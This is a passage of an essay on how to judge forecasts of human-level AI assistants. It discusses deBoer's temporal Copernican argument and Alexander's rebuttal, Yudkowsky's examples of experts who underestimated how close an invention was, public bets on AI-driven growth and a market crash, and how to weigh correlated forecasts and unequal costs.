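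Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, because few people make them without a reason. Examples are a salesman who admits that his AI agent needs supervision, and a long-standing sceptic who says that it no longer does. People also reveal their beliefs by what they give up. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews names three people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it was a bad bet, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. All three were right about AI's importance, but Matthews chose them knowing how things had turned out. Writers rarely publish similar essays about people who spent their twenties on technologies that failed, such as hyperloop.

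The best-informed people usually work at the labs, so they have something to gain from the claims they make. Giving independent researchers inside access, as Anthropic did with METR, helps to check those claims, but it helps less when the company redacts the findings.

### Does every age think itself special?

deBoer's broadest argument doesn't depend on AI at all. deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, supposes that humanity will exist for 300,000 years in total and that a person lives for 100. He asks how likely it is that one person's lifetime would happen to contain the most important period in history. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the heavens, and deBoer thinks we should presume that our time isn't special either. In his later essay he adds that people in every era have expected the world to be transformed, from the Jacobins to a Xhosa girl whose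 prophecy led her community to slaughter its cattle.

DeBoer gives his lifetime's share of human history as 0.33%. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, corrects this to 0.033%, which would make the argument ten times stronger if it worked. His main objection is that the answer depends on what we count. Asteroids strike at random times, so counting years is right for them. To estimate the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now, we should count people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For inventions, we should count technological progress. Measuring progress by proportional growth in productivity or world output, Alexander estimates that 15–20% of it so far has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

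He uses 15%, and because two changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened before, he puts the chance of another in a given lifetime at about 30%. The method is crude and rests on only two cases. But even if his estimate is three times too high, the chance is about 10%, which is about 300 times what deBoer's argument implies.

Alexander's 30% figure doesn't support a forecast that the change will come in 2027. Spread evenly over an 80-year lifetime, it is only about 4% a decade. Anyone who expects the change soon needs evidence about AI, and with such evidence the starting figure matters much less. One of his readers compared deBoer's reasoning to citing the low accident rate of airliners after a wing has come off.

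deBoer's argument is also about claims of a turning point in history, and a human-level assistant might not be one. The washing machine did a laundress's work, but people don't treat its invention as the start of a new era. The point about human vanity is a good reason to demand strong evidence from people who promise an end to ageing, but a much weaker reason to doubt that software will be able to do the accounts.

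His other test is "show me". He says cars had visibly changed America within 25 years of going on sale to the masses, and anyone on a hilltop at night could see that a town had electricity. This is a fair way to judge whether a revolution has happened, but it doesn't work as a forecast. Cars would also have failed the test in their fourth year, and ChatGPT came out only four years ago.

### Fifty years away, two years before

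Yudkowsky's best-known examples, by contrast, are of experts who underestimated how close a technology was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years off, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if even inventors failed to foresee their own success, an expert who says AGI is decades away is mostly reporting that he doesn't yet see how to build it.

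Yudkowsky took these stories from inventions that arrived. Suppose experts said "50 years" about 100 inventions, and four of them came within five years. A writer who told only those four stories would have just as good an essay, even though the experts were right to expect a long wait for the other 96. Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He notes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and argues that it felt the same to them when it was close.

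The first comment under the essay explains why such surprises needn't be mistakes. Before each roll, someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more, even if the next roll turns out to be the last. If inventions arrive like that, with a steady small chance each year, the experts' expected wait never shrinks, and some of them will always look foolish afterwards for having predicted a long wait just before an invention arrived.

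So "decades away" from an expert is weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts say it 90% of the time when an invention is more than ten years off and 60% of the time when it is closer. Hearing it should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the invention arrives within ten years from 20% to about 14%. Heavy promotion has a similarly small effect in the other direction.

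An expert's reasons can be worth more than their conclusion. Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said a robot could not put away dishes without breaking them, and the other said AI could not score highly on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result reached about 70% on the schemas, well above the earlier 50–60% but short of the 80–90% that the researcher had ruled out. The prediction about dishes has held up for much longer.

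He concluded that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be sure what will be impossible in ten. That goes a little too far. A doctor may not know which of her patient's symptoms will improve by Friday and still be confident that the patient won't run a marathon this year. A whole job requires many abilities, so someone can reasonably doubt that AI will do all of it without knowing which ability will come last. But a sceptic who has thought about it should be able to name a few candidates.

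### Write down the date and the odds

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that he could learn little from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, partly because many were too vague to score. After language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, Planned Obsolescence urged experts to register their forecasts for the next two years.

Bets are a good way to make people state their forecasts precisely. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of one from August. Three people have staked a total of $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Two others have staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. At these odds, the first side breaks even on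 average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Two people who put the chance at 25% and 5% should therefore take opposite sides, though both think it probably won't happen.

deBoer has offered a wager too, and deserves credit for it. According to Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, he chose economic measures because nobody can keep redefining them, as people do with AGI. He wins if the economy is still "normal" on February 14, 2029. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, lists some of the conditions, all of which must hold. Unemployment can be no higher than 18%, for example, and productivity can't have grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over three. Those limits are generous. Productivity could grow by 6% a year, roughly three times its usual pace, and deBoer could still collect. zeshen would take his side on everything except a condition that no occupational category loses half its jobs, since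 some categories are very small.

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. They agreed that a crash would require at least two of three things, including annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and below $400 million at Anthropic. Both companies took in many times those amounts in a single quarter this year, so Remmelt has lost. But he staked $5,000 to win $25,000, which made sense if the chance of a crash was above about 17%. Losing one bet at those odds shows very little about his judgment, though the results of ten such bets would show more.

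The reasons given for a forecast also need dates, because the evidence can change. In the spring of 2025, sceptics could point to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve and on which the best models scored below 5%. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% by February 2026, though they aren't sure that this reflects general reasoning rather than skill at one kind of puzzle. Even so, anyone who had cited the puzzles as a reason to expect human-level assistants only in the distant future should have moved their forecast closer or found another reason.

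It helps to decide in advance what would change your mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume a long wait should reconsider when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach two working weeks in about six months, at least on tidy tasks and with a 50% success rate.

### Count related forecasters once

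Agreement among forecasters counts for more when they worked from separate evidence. Suppose ten forecasters agree, and each forecast is twice as likely if the assistant is coming within ten years as if it isn't (another invented figure). If all ten used separate evidence, the reader should double her odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, which raises her probability from 20% to more than 99%. If all ten relied on the same METR report, she should double her odds only once, which raises it to 33%.

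Real forecasters are between these extremes. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. In November 2026 several groups moved their dates closer within days of one another, partly because of the same evidence from Anthropic. Sceptics also rely on shared evidence, and three columnists who cite the same survey of disappointed executives should be counted as one source of evidence.

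Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it, but they consider forecasts of a specific year weak. That is reasonable, though these sources are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys also read about the models.

### Two dates and unequal costs

A forecast of human-level assistants needs separate dates for capability and deployment, because different decisions depend on each. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety rules on what AI can do in tests, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can start once the effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but the funding and retraining places have to be arranged earlier because the legislation takes years. Both economic wagers concern deployment, so deBoer might still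 win even if an excellent AI bookkeeper existed in 2028.

People often say that we should plan for near dates because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas experts and testing facilities would still be useful if it came in 2050. But they warn that badly designed early rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They also warn that the argument can justify almost any expense if mentioning a catastrophe is enough. They therefore favour measures that would be useful on any timeline.

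The harm a mistake would do should affect people's decisions but not their probability estimates. In an invented example, a bookkeeper can take a $1,000 course in supervising AI systems, which would save her $20,000 in lost income if a remote-worker assistant arrives within ten years. The course is worth taking if the chance of that is above 5%. Selling her practice now would also save her $20,000 if the assistant arrives but would cost her $40,000 if it doesn't, so selling makes sense only if the chance is above about 67%. Whether the chance is 28% or 61%, she should take the course and keep her practice.
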